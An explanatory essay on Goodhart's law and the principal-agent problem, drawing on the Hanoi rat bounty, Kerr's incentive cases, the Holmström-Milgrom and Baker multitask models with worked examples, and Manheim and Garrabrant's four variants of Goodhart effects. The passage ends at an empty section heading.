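# Goodhart's law and the principal-agent problem: why organisations drift from their goals

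## What do Goodhart's law and the principal-agent problem say?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a useful guide once people use it to direct or reward work. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975. In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, which has its own interests and knows things the principal does not. Most organisations face both problems. The managers of a hospital, a ministry or a firm can rarely measure directly what the organisation exists to achieve, so they track proxies, and they rely on staff they cannot watch all day. Together, the two problems can make an organisation drift from its purpose even if nobody in it intends that.

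### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial administration of Hanoi set out to kill the city's rats. Its engineers had laid modern sewers, and brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China had settled in them and were climbing the pipes into French homes. Plague was spreading through southern China, and researchers had recently found that rat fleas carry it. Michael Vann, the historian who came across the campaign's records in a French archive, described the officials' panic to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.

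The city first hired Vietnamese workers to hunt in the sewers. Vann read out their daily totals on Freakonomics, a radio programme about economics. The totals rose from hundreds in the first week to 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, but the supply still seemed endless. The sewer workers found the job revolting and went on strike. Officials then offered the public a bounty of about a penny a rat. Claimants only had to bring in the tail because nobody at city hall wanted thousands of dead rats delivered there, Vann told Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

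People handed in thousands of tails. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails just outside the city, then found people in suburban villages farming rats for the bounty. Some farmers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed again. Smugglers brought in more rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. The authorities concluded that harsher measures, such as quarantining the sick and burning their belongings, worked better against plague.

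This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The authorities' *goal*, what they were there to achieve whether or not anyone could measure it, was a city with fewer rats and no plague. Nobody can count the living rats in a sewer, so the officials counted tails as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. Paying for tails turned the proxy into a *target*. The *incentive strength*, how much the reward changes when the measured result changes by one unit, was a penny a tail. The authorities were the principal, and anyone who brought in a tail was an agent. The authorities could not observe what the agents did in the villages beforehand. Economists call such conduct *hidden action* or moral hazard. Breeding rats for their tails was *gaming*, because it raised the proxy and did nothing for the goal. The gaming arose from a large *distortion*, a mismatch between what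 raises the proxy and what advances the goal, since a farmer who wanted more tails next month had good reason to keep rats alive.

The farms show that a tail no longer meant a dead rat, but they do not show that Hanoi ended up with more rats than before, because the archive sheets that Vann found list only the rats killed. There is even less support for a better-known story, in which residents of colonial Delhi bred cobras for a bounty and released them when the payments stopped. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) found nothing to suggest that it ever happened.

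### Three wordings of the law

Goodhart's version came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply as a way to control inflation. Economists have several narrow and broad definitions of the money supply, and each central bank tended to choose the one that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the definitions the central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

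Goodhart had seen one of these collapses up close. Around 1970 he worked on estimates at the Bank that suggested a fairly stable link between broad money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its ceilings on lending by commercial banks, which it did in 1971. Within a couple of years the link had broken down, with broad money growing far faster than incomes could account for. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thought much of the explanation was that the commercial banks, now free to compete, bid so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again.

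The figures in this episode were genuine. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Economists know a closely related idea as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people it governs, so estimates made under the old policy mislead. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that critique and is somewhat broader. He also observed that authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore manipulation of the result when they notice it.

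Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had independently reached a similar idea, which he formulated as early as 1969. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. For example, American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers distorted the statistic by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Worse, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, very likely including some he had not committed, which undermined justice as well as the statistic. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.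 The researcher David Manheim, in Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (2016), thinks Campbell probably deserves more credit than Goodhart for the law as people now cite it.

The more recent, popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published it in 1997 in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) traces it to a chapter on accountability that Keith Hoskin published in 1996. As Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart’s Law*, Strathern was discussing examination results. The more everyone expects students to get a good class of degree, the less employers can learn from degree class about which students are better.

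These sentences differ in meaning, although people quote them interchangeably. Goodhart's is about a statistical link between two quantities, and it can hold even where nobody is being assessed. Campbell's includes damage to the activity itself, and the corruption grows as people rely more on the measure. Strathern's is only about the measure, and it is categorical, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to". These differences matter when weighing evidence. In the examination case, if students had all learned more than their predecessors, the teaching would have improved, but the degree class could still have become useless for telling them apart. That would fit Strathern's sentence but not the second half of Campbell's, which is about damage to the activity.

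The term *Goodhart effect* can cover all of this if it means that the link between proxy and goal weakens or reverses once people optimise the proxy. Manheim objects that Goodhart's original claim is at least sometimes false, and he reads Goodhart as predicting that a correlation will vanish rather than reverse. Reversal does seem possible, though, since on a Hanoi rat farm more tails meant more live rats.

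### Differing interests and unequal information

The principal-agent problem arises when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. If their interests were identical, the principal would lose nothing by not monitoring the agent. And if the principal could see everything, it could pay the agent only for the right acts, an outcome economists call the *first best*.

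The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose book *Bureaucracy* Manheim draws on, asked whether managers of a public agency can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Officials in Hanoi saw neither the hunting nor how many rats survived it. The rat farms would have failed if an inspector could have traced each tail back to its rat, or if the city could have reliably counted the rats in the sewers and paid for a fall in that number.

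A Goodhart effect can occur without any conflict between two parties. When Manheim posted links to his work on Twitter, he noticed that "engagement", the site's count of how people interact with a post, was much higher if he added a picture of an interesting passage. The detailed figures showed that people were clicking on the picture to read it instead of following the link, so engagement rose while fewer people read the article. Manheim was both principal and agent, so he had no one to hide information from. He had drifted towards a poor proxy because it was available and he had never quite decided what he was using Twitter for.

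The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Manheim gives sales as an example of a job with a clear measure, especially once a firm adjusts the sales figure for profitability. Suppose a salesperson on a fixed salary takes most afternoons off. Profitable sales fall and the figure falls with them, so the measure is still good, and nobody has gamed it. But the manager can't tell from a low figure whether the salesperson was idle or had a bad year with difficult customers, and so pays the same salary for less work.

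Real cases tend to mix the two. In 2007 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, offered hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail, a scheme Freakonomics later investigated. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who monitored the scheme, had estimated the herd at around 1,000. A year and a half later, hunters had reported killing more pigs than that, but the population had grown. Some reports were hard to believe, such as 30 pigs from a sandy hill where the army drives tanks, and people in the local meat trade recalled customers who wanted to buy tails from farm pigs. False claims like these would be hidden action and gaming. Honest hunters also did harm. The army let them use cafeteria leftovers as bait, and a hunter who shot three or four pigs at the bait might leave fifteen others well fed and more wary. The end of a drought also meant more food in the woods. Nobody knows how much each cause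 contributed, so the increase is weak evidence of cheating.

### Conflict without a contract

Manheim proposed in his essay that Goodhart's law is in a sense "just principal-agent conflicts in regulatory, as opposed to contractual, domains". Under a contract, the parties agree on terms, and the principal can choose its agent, bargain again or end the arrangement. A regulator sets a rule for whoever falls under it. In Hanoi, for example, the city set a price and the villages responded to it without signing a contract.

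His argument starts from control theory. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved, roughly, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Manheim takes this to mean that regulating a system perfectly requires knowing what will happen in every state it can be in. An engineer may come close to that with a simple machine, but someone in charge of a workforce or an industry has to simplify. People who know the rules and have their own aims can then exploit whatever the simplified model leaves out. Employees learn how the bonus scheme works, for example, and drug companies learn the regulator's requirements for approval and look for the cheapest way to meet them.

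In statistical terms, a measure can be an unbiased estimate of the goal across everything people might do, yet badly biased across what they choose to do once they are rewarded for scoring well on it. Before the bounty, a severed rat tail in Hanoi almost certainly came from a dead rat. The bounty gave people a reason to cut tails off live rats in large numbers, so the tails handed in were no longer reliable evidence of dead rats.

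The proposal fits Hanoi well and some other cases less well. British banks in the early 1970s had interests of their own, but the rates they offered on deposits were hardly secret. The Bank of England did not know how they would behave under new rules, which is different from being unable to see what an agent is doing. Manheim's Twitter account does not fit at all, because it involves no second party. His qualifier "in a sense" therefore matters, and he later helped to sort Goodhart effects into four variants, some of which involve no conflict of interest. These cases are still consistent with a narrower claim, that where a measure governs people who have aims of their own, the principal-agent problem gives a reason to expect a Goodhart effect. Manheim also makes the much stronger claim that the resulting distortion is inevitable.

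### What "emergent" adds

A pattern is emergent when it arises from the way the parts of a system interact and nobody planned it. Manheim writes that a company's staff are not necessarily against its larger goal. They pursue their own goals within its rules, and what the company does is the combined result of these pursuits, which may conflict. That result can be good, as when Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the town by pursuing their own income. *Emergent dysfunction* is a bad collective result that members' choices produce together, though none of them aimed at it. If it lasts, so that what the organisation does departs permanently from its stated goal, the result is *drift*.

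In Hanoi, the farmers and smugglers wanted the bounty money, and the officials took the large number of tails as proof that their plan was working. None of them had to want more rats for the plan to fail. Vann describes the affair as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule, and some villagers may well have enjoyed making fools of the French. But a farmer with no interest in politics would have bred rats for the same bounty, so the outcome did not require sabotage. Removing the people responsible for such a failure therefore achieves little if their replacements will face the same incentive.

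Manheim also claims that such behaviour can persist in bureaucracies even when everyone involved sees that it is maladaptive. He says something similar happens between departments. Sales staff on commission promise customers extra features at a low price, and the engineers then have to deliver an inferior product, while the sales figures look excellent throughout. His evidence for this is a collection of *Dilbert* cartoons. Many people who have worked in a large firm will recognise the pattern, but their recognition is far from proof of it.

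## Why do people neglect the work that is not measured?

Management scholars described the pattern in Manheim's sales department long before economists could model it. In 1975 Steven Kerr published a collection of such cases from medicine, sport, universities and business. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes a large insurance company whose managers wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately. They judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were paid too little complained, but those who were paid too much usually kept quiet. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have delayed payment, when the company also monitored delays. New employees soon learned the office rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

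Kerr argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often neglecting everything else. Professors, for example, divide their time between teaching and research. Society hopes they will teach well, but good teaching brings them little reward, and publications impress other universities more because they are easier to document. A professor who neglects students to publish is responding sensibly to these rewards. Kerr put much of the blame on managers' fondness for simple, countable standards and their habit of rewarding the most visible parts of a job.

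Kerr's "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" offers little on how strong a reward should be, or on whether a weak reward for A is better than none. The economic theory of the time did not answer these questions either. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits with some embarrassment that the standard model could not represent the problem in Kerr's title, because its measure of output covered everything the principal cared about except wages.

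### Pay for a single task

In that standard model, an agent decides how much effort to put into one task. Output equals effort plus or minus luck, and the principal sees only the output. The agent receives a fixed salary plus a share of output, α, which is the incentive strength. An agent who keeps all of each extra pound will work as hard as the principal could wish, but will also bear all the luck. Most people dislike risk to their income, so the principal has to pay them extra to accept it. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the share that best balances effort against risk:

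α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance of the luck, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If the agent does not mind risk, or luck plays no part, the best share is 1. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the best share is a half.

In this model, the measure's only fault is noise. A stronger incentive always produces more of what the principal wants, and the only reason to limit the incentive is the cost of the risk. Kerr's professors do not fit this model, because they put in enough effort but neglected teaching in favour of research.

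### Pay for one task among several

In Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the agent chooses efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each task or aspect of a task. These efforts cost the agent C(t) and bring the principal a benefit B(t). The principal cannot see the efforts, and may not see the benefit, but does see a set of signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what the efforts contribute and ε is random error with covariance matrix Σ. Some tasks may have an accurate signal, some a poor one and some none. Pay is linear in the signals. The agent receives αᵀx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α gives the rate paid on each signal.

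The agent picks the efforts that bring the most pay net of their cost. The principal foresees this and sets the rates that maximise what the two gain together:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ rαᵀΣα

If errors are normally distributed and the agent's risk aversion is constant, the last term is the cost of the risk the agent bears. The fixed sum β drops out because it only divides the gain between the principal and the agent.

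Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and self-expression in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. Both could be right. Whether teachers neglect other work depends on whether an extra hour of drill makes that work harder to fit in. It usually does, because a day has only so many hours, and economists then call the tasks substitutes. Rewarding drill therefore discourages class discussion, because a teacher who spends an hour on discussion gives up the pay for an hour of drill.

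Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between t₁ hours of drill and t₂ hours of discussion, and the value to the pupils is √(t₁ × t₂), so neither is worth anything without the other. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5, eight hours of drill and two of discussion give √(8 × 2) = 4, and ten hours of drill alone give zero. The teacher works equally hard in all three cases, but someone who looked only at the hours of drill would see them double between the first case and the last, while the value to the pupils fell to zero.

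A fixed salary gives this teacher no reason to favour either activity. If the teacher is willing to work the ten hours anyway, the school can ask for five of each. Any bonus on test scores, however small, makes an hour of drill pay better than an hour of discussion, so the teacher spends all ten hours on drill. The teacher may add an eleventh hour, but will spend that on drill too. A penalty for good scores would be no better, since the teacher would then avoid drill altogether.

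Holmström and Milgrom prove the general result for a building contractor whose punctuality a homeowner can measure, but whose courtesy and attention to detail the homeowner cannot. A fixed wage is better than any linear bonus under four conditions. The job must be worthless without the unmeasured work. The principal must have no information about that work. The burden on the agent must depend only on total effort, so that an hour on one activity is no harder than an hour on another. And the agent must be willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the principal asks. Under these conditions, the fixed wage is best even if the contractor does not mind risk and the measure of punctuality is perfect.

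The condition about willingness departs from earlier models, which generally treated all work as unpleasant. Holmström and Milgrom suppose instead that people enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only to work more than that.

With less extreme assumptions, the answer becomes a matter of degree. If drill displaces some discussion, but not hour for hour, the best rate for test scores is proportional to

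B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value of a little more drill, B₂ is the value of a little more discussion, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of discussion the teacher gives up for each extra unit of drill. Say an extra hour of drill is worth 3 and an extra hour of discussion 4. If the hour of drill displaces half an hour of discussion, the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1, which justifies a modest bonus. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the gain is nil and so is the best bonus, however accurately the tests measure basic skills. The effect can also run the other way. If preparing a drill lesson makes it easier to lead a discussion, a bonus for scores will produce more of both.

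A school might also have a poor measure of discussion, such as an occasional inspection. If teachers can move hours freely between the two activities, the school has to reward both equally, or teachers will abandon the one that pays less. But a high rate on a noisy measure makes their pay depend heavily on luck, so the school has to keep both rates low, including the one for test scores. It can avoid this only by changing the job, for example by giving the two kinds of teaching to different teachers.

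### Evidence for the trade-off

The fixed-wage result helps explain why so many employees receive no incentive pay even where good measures of output exist. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of American fast-food chains. A franchisee, who owns the restaurant, pays the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and keeps the rest. The manager of a similar chain-owned restaurant typically has no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Franchisees also gain if their restaurant becomes more valuable, so they have reason to look after it as well as to increase sales. A large sales bonus would give a salaried manager, who doesn't own the restaurant, no such reason to look after it.

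Holmström and Milgrom find a similar pattern in building work. Home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include one. They suggest that commercial clients are better able to specify and check quality, so they can reward speed without losing quality. These explanations are plausible but came after the observations. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation for remodelling, that homeowners often change the design and so would nullify any deadline.

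Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran a more direct test in Chinese factories. They offered workers bonuses for quantity and had inspectors check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers sacrificed quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those on a flat base salary, perhaps because those whose base pay was a piece rate were already concentrating on quantity. Earlier results were also mixed. A 2013 version of the paper lists several observational studies that generally support the theory, and several field experiments, designed for other purposes, in which incentives for quantity had no detectable effect on quality.

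### Distortion without risk

Workers' dislike of risk is a doubtful explanation for weak incentives. Prendergast (2000), in *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, argues that pay depends more on output in uncertain settings, although the single-task model implies that it should depend less. When a firm does not know what its workers should be doing, it cannot assign tasks and check that they do them, so it has to leave the decisions to the workers and pay for results.

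Distortion can limit incentives on its own, as the economist George Baker argued in 1992. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk. The simplest version of the model leaves out the dislike of risk. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, trace its set-up to a 1994 article by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

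The agent chooses two actions, a = (a₁, a₂). Their value to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, where f lists the value that a unit of each action adds. The measure equals g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, where g lists how much a unit of each action adds to the measure. The agent's cost of effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of an action is more costly than the one before. Value and measure may also contain random error, but this averages out for an agent who does not mind risk.

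In the first best, each action rises until the cost of one more unit equals its value, which happens at a = f. The total value is then |f|², where |f| is the length of f, and the total cost is half that, so the joint gain is ½|f|².

In reality the principal can only pay a bonus rate b for each unit of the measure. The agent raises each action until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a = bg. Value minus cost is then

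S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

The value grows in proportion to b, but the cost grows with its square. The gain is largest where the slope, f·g − b|g|², is zero. Since f·g equals |f||g| cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows, the best rate is

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f|/|g|) cos θ

Substituting this rate into S(b) gives a gain of ½|f|² cos² θ, so the best linear bonus achieves a fraction cos² θ of the first-best gain.

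The ratio |f|/|g| is only a matter of scale. If a factory weighs its output in grams instead of kilograms, the measure becomes a thousand times larger and the best bonus rate a thousand times smaller, but nothing else changes. The angle between the two arrows measures the distortion. When they point the same way, the share is 1 and a bonus can achieve the first best. The share falls to a half at 45 degrees and to zero at 90 degrees, where it is best to pay no bonus.

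If a unit of quantity is worth 3 and a unit of quality is worth 4, but the measure counts only quantity, then f = (3, 4) and g = (1, 0). The first best is three units of quantity and four of quality, which are worth 25 and cost 12.5, leaving a gain of 12.5. The length of f is 5 and cos θ is 3/5, so the best bonus rate is 5 × 3/5 = 3. At that rate, the gain is (3/5)², or 36 per cent, of the first-best gain.

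| Bonus rate | Quantity | Quality | Value to the principal | Cost to the agent | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 24 | 32 | −8 |

Strengthening the incentive on a distorted measure helps up to a point and then does harm. Each extra unit of quantity is worth 3, and up to a rate of 3 it costs less than that to produce. Above that rate, the agent also produces units that cost more than they are worth. At a rate of 6, twice the best rate, the gain has gone, and at 8 the two parties would be better off with no bonus at all. The principal bears this loss, because an agent who is free to refuse the job will want at least 32 for effort that produces only 24. Measured performance still rises from each row to the next.

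Quality is zero in every row of the table, including the first, so the bonus has drawn no effort away from it. As Gibbons notes, this cost formula rules out competition between the actions for the agent's attention. The harm comes entirely from too much quantity. The teacher with ten hours, by contrast, was already doing valuable unmeasured work that the bonus could displace, so the harm began with the smallest bonus. Whether a weak incentive on a distorted measure helps at all therefore depends partly on what people would do without it.

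The formula also covers gaming. Suppose that only real work has value, f = (1, 0), but manipulation raises the measure as much as real work does, g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, the best rate is ½, and the gain is half of the first best. A rate of 1, which would be ideal if the measure responded only to real work, leads the agent to put as much effort into manipulation as into real work, and the joint gain is zero.

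Baker also used the model to argue that a measure is valuable if paying for it leads people to do valuable things. A close past correlation with the goal, which is commonly believed to make a measure good, can be poor evidence of this. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The two may correlate well because both rise and fall with the business cycle, which the division's manager cannot influence. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, whereas the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager whose pay depends on earnings has reason to neglect the long run.

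### Limits of the models

Both multitask models consider only linear pay, although other schemes can do better in theory. James Mirrlees showed for the single-task model that a fixed wage combined with a harsh penalty for very bad results can come as close as one likes to the first best. Holmström calls that example extremely unrealistic, partly because it gives the agent only one decision. A salesperson with a monthly target, by contrast, can see how the month is going and may push sales into the next month if the target is already met or out of reach. A constant commission removes that incentive because every sale earns the same whenever it comes. In 1987 Holmström and Milgrom proved that, under fairly special assumptions, linear pay is the best scheme when the agent can keep adjusting effort over time.

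However, many real bonus plans are not linear, so they encourage this gaming of timing in addition to any distortion in the measure. Gibbons recounts that division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the firm.

The models also cover a single period with a formal contract. Gibbons and Kaplan point out that people who deal with each other repeatedly can do better. A manager may have a fair idea of someone's whole contribution, even if no auditor or court could verify it, and can promise a bonus based on that judgement. The promise is credible as long as the manager values the future relationship more than the money saved by breaking it. But a continuing relationship also creates incentives outside the contract.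 Holmström notes that employees work to impress their superiors and win promotion, and that some signs of good performance are much more visible than others. Even after a school replaces bonuses with fixed salaries, a teacher may still concentrate on the tests if the head teacher promotes people whose pupils score well.

The agents in these models care only about their own pay and effort. Kerr acknowledged that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees want to do their job well without formal reward, but called the employer in such cases "only a fortunate bystander". The fixed-wage result depends on a modest amount of such goodwill, since the agent has to do unrewarded work in the proportions the principal asks for. The models take this willingness as given, so they cannot show whether bonuses would weaken it.

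Another objection is that the principal's own goals may conflict. Boettger and Greer (1994) argue in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. The models assume that the principal has settled this conflict, since a single function B(t), or a single list f, fixes how much each activity is worth. A university that has never decided how much teaching matters compared with research has no f to judge its measures against.

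## In what ways can a measure come apart from its goal?

In the multitask model, a measure fails because agents shift their effort towards what it counts. A measure can also fail when nobody responds to it. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later defined them more precisely and divided them into subtypes.

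"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes a principal, called the regulator, that faces a set of possible states of the world. Each state s has a true value to the principal, G(s), and a score on the measure, M(s). The principal cannot act on G, so it sets a bar c and accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c. A firm does this when it hires everyone who scores at least 80 on a test, which narrows the pool of candidates without changing any of them. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from this kind of selection alone. Causal effects arise when the principal intervenes in the world, and adversarial effects when someone with other aims also acts.

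### Regressional effects: selecting for luck

A principal that selects for a high score selects for both the goal and the difference between the score and the goal. In the hiring test, a candidate's score M is ability G plus an error from things like a good night's sleep or a lucky choice of questions. Some error is unavoidable because a test can contain only so many questions. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* adds that a proxy used to decide a competition now cannot include outcomes that appear only later.

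Let ability and error be independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b. Among candidates who score m, the frequency of ability g is proportional to

exp(−g²/2a) × exp(−(m − g)²/2b)

The first factor is how common that ability is, and the second is how common the error is that would lift it to m. As a function of g, the product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where g/a = (m − g)/b. Solving for g gives

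E[G | M = m] = m × a/(a + b)

If ability and luck have equal variances, the expected ability is half the score, so a score of 4 implies an expected ability of 2. A candidate could also score 4 with an ability of 4 and no luck, but such high ability is very rare. If both variances are 1, an ability of 2 with 2 points of luck is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely.

The firm was right to prefer this candidate to one who scored 3, whose expected ability is 1.5, but it will be disappointed if it expected an ability of 4. The score is also much less useful for telling the best candidates apart. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all applicants but about 0.27 among those who score above 4, because their scores lie close together while their abilities still vary a good deal.

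Manheim and Garrabrant call this the simplest Goodhart effect and the most fundamental, because every inexact measure is subject to it. The firm could detect it by giving candidates a second test whose errors were independent of the first's. Candidates who scored around 4 on the first test would average around 2 on the second, although nobody's ability had changed. The firm could predict the size of the drop from a trial in which ordinary applicants took both tests.

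### Extremal effects: leaving the known range

An extremal effect occurs when selection leads to states very different from those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. Suppose a company hires outside call centres, and its records show that agents take between 20 and 30 calls a day and that the busier centres solve more customers' problems. Suppose also that an agent who takes x calls solves x − x²/100 problems, because hurried calls go wrong more often. That makes 16 problems at 20 calls and 21 at 30. A straight line through those two points fits the records well and predicts 46 problems at 80 calls. The company then searches more widely and hires a centre whose agents take 80 calls a day. Those agents each solve 80 − 64 = 16 problems a day, the same as agents who take 20 calls.

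Manheim and Garrabrant call this subtype *model insufficiency*. The same curve holds everywhere, but the company approximated it from a narrow range. Better data from that range might have shown the bend. In the other subtype, *change in regime*, the process itself is different beyond some boundary, for example if the telephone system starts cutting callers off above 60 calls. The company could not then predict the change from data below the boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, which changes the link between measured wind and damage at the top of the scale.

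The first warning sign is a chosen option outside the range of past data. The company could also raise its bar in steps and count the problems solved at each step. A purely regressional shortfall would grow in proportion to the score, but here the results curve away from the forecast and then fall.

### Causal effects: copying a habit of successful firms

In a causal Goodhart effect, the principal's own intervention changes the relationship between the measure and the goal. For example, a struggling firm notices that profitable firms give their staff free lunches. It starts serving lunches too, but its profits do not improve, because the lunches at the other firms were a result of profit.

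Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three subtypes by where the principal intervenes. In *metric manipulation*, the principal sets the measure directly and changes nothing else, as the firm does when it orders the lunches. In an *intermediary intervention*, the principal changes something on the causal path from the goal to the measure. For example, if profits create spare cash and spare cash pays for lunches, a firm that borrows money will have the cash and the lunches but no more profit than before.

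In a *shared cause intervention*, the principal acts on a cause of both the measure and the goal. Good managers might raise profits and also look after their staff. If the owner of a chain puts an equally good manager in every branch, profits may rise everywhere, but the owner can no longer tell from the staff lunches which branches are profitable. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests whose results correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains every pupil in test-taking weakens that correlation. The intervention may do good overall and still make the measure less useful for the next decision.

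A measure can diverge from its goal even when the people using it understand how the two are related. A developer may understand perfectly how wind speed varies across a region, but if it builds enough windmills in one place, they will slow the wind there, and the old relationship between location and wind speed will no longer hold.

Mistakes about causes matter much less when a principal only selects among existing options. An investor who buys shares in firms with free lunches will own firms that are more profitable than average, whether the lunches cause the profits or the reverse. Manheim and Garrabrant list several such mistakes, including overlooking a shared cause, an intermediary or an additional influence on the measure. They class the consequences as regressional or extremal when the principal only selects.

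The clearest way to test whether free lunches raise profits is a trial. A chain could introduce them in randomly chosen branches and see whether profits there rise more than elsewhere. Without a trial, it could at least check whether successful firms became profitable before or after they began serving lunch.

### Adversarial effects: gaming by someone with other aims

In an adversarial effect, an agent whose goals differ from the principal's makes the measure fail. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these effects by whether the principal offers an incentive.

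They call the first class *adversarial misalignment* and connect it with Campbell's law. The agent knows which measure the principal will use and selects first. Suppose head office funds the projects with the best forecasts, and a forecast equals a project's true value plus an error X. A division manager, who prefers projects that enlarge the division, draws up the shortlist by ranking all projects by G_A × X, where G_A is a project's value to the manager. This product is high for projects that suit the manager and have forecasts that are too high, and for projects that would hurt the manager and have forecasts that are too low. Head office then rejects the projects with poor forecasts, and those that remain suit the manager, who has not falsified any figures. If the errors average zero, the manager's ranking does not correlate with the manager's interests until head office makes its choice.

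*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) cites a real case from electricity markets, where a known optimisation method sets production and prices. An owner of power plants or power lines can time maintenance so that the method sets prices that favour the owner. The energy company Enron did this, legally according to Manheim.

If the principal does offer an incentive, Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failures *cobra effects*, after the doubtful story from Delhi. The reward makes the agent want to raise the measure, in addition to whatever it wanted before. Suppose a company pays its support staff a bonus for every customer query they close. In a *normal cobra effect*, the staff raise the count through a cause that was absent or constant in the earlier data. They might open queries themselves and close them a minute later,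 much as villagers around Hanoi bred rats. In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the staff only choose among existing queries, taking the easy ones and leaving the hard ones. Every closed query is genuine, but the count becomes a worse measure of how much help customers received.

Goodhart himself has worked on a formal model of manipulation. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), a statistician, such as a lender predicting repayment, fits a formula to historical data that nobody has manipulated and then publishes it. Each point of some characteristic adds β to an applicant's predicted result. Future applicants can inflate the characteristic by an amount a, at a cost of ½ca². They inflate it until the cost of a little more equals the gain, at a = β/c, which raises the prediction by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each applicant inflates the characteristic by half a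 point and gains one point in the prediction, at a cost of 0.5.

Because everyone in this example gains one point, the ranking of applicants does not change, and a lender that knows how hard manipulation is can subtract one point from every prediction. The applicants still have to manipulate, since an honest one would now look worse than the rest, so they all spend effort without gaining an advantage. If manipulation were easier for some applicants than for others, the ranking would also become less accurate.

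Gaming is a likely explanation if the number of closed queries jumps when the company announces the bonus, but a satisfaction survey that the staff do not know about shows no change. A manager's filtering of a shortlist is harder to detect, because every item on the list may be accurate. Head office would have to examine the projects that the manager left out.

### When the loss becomes a reversal

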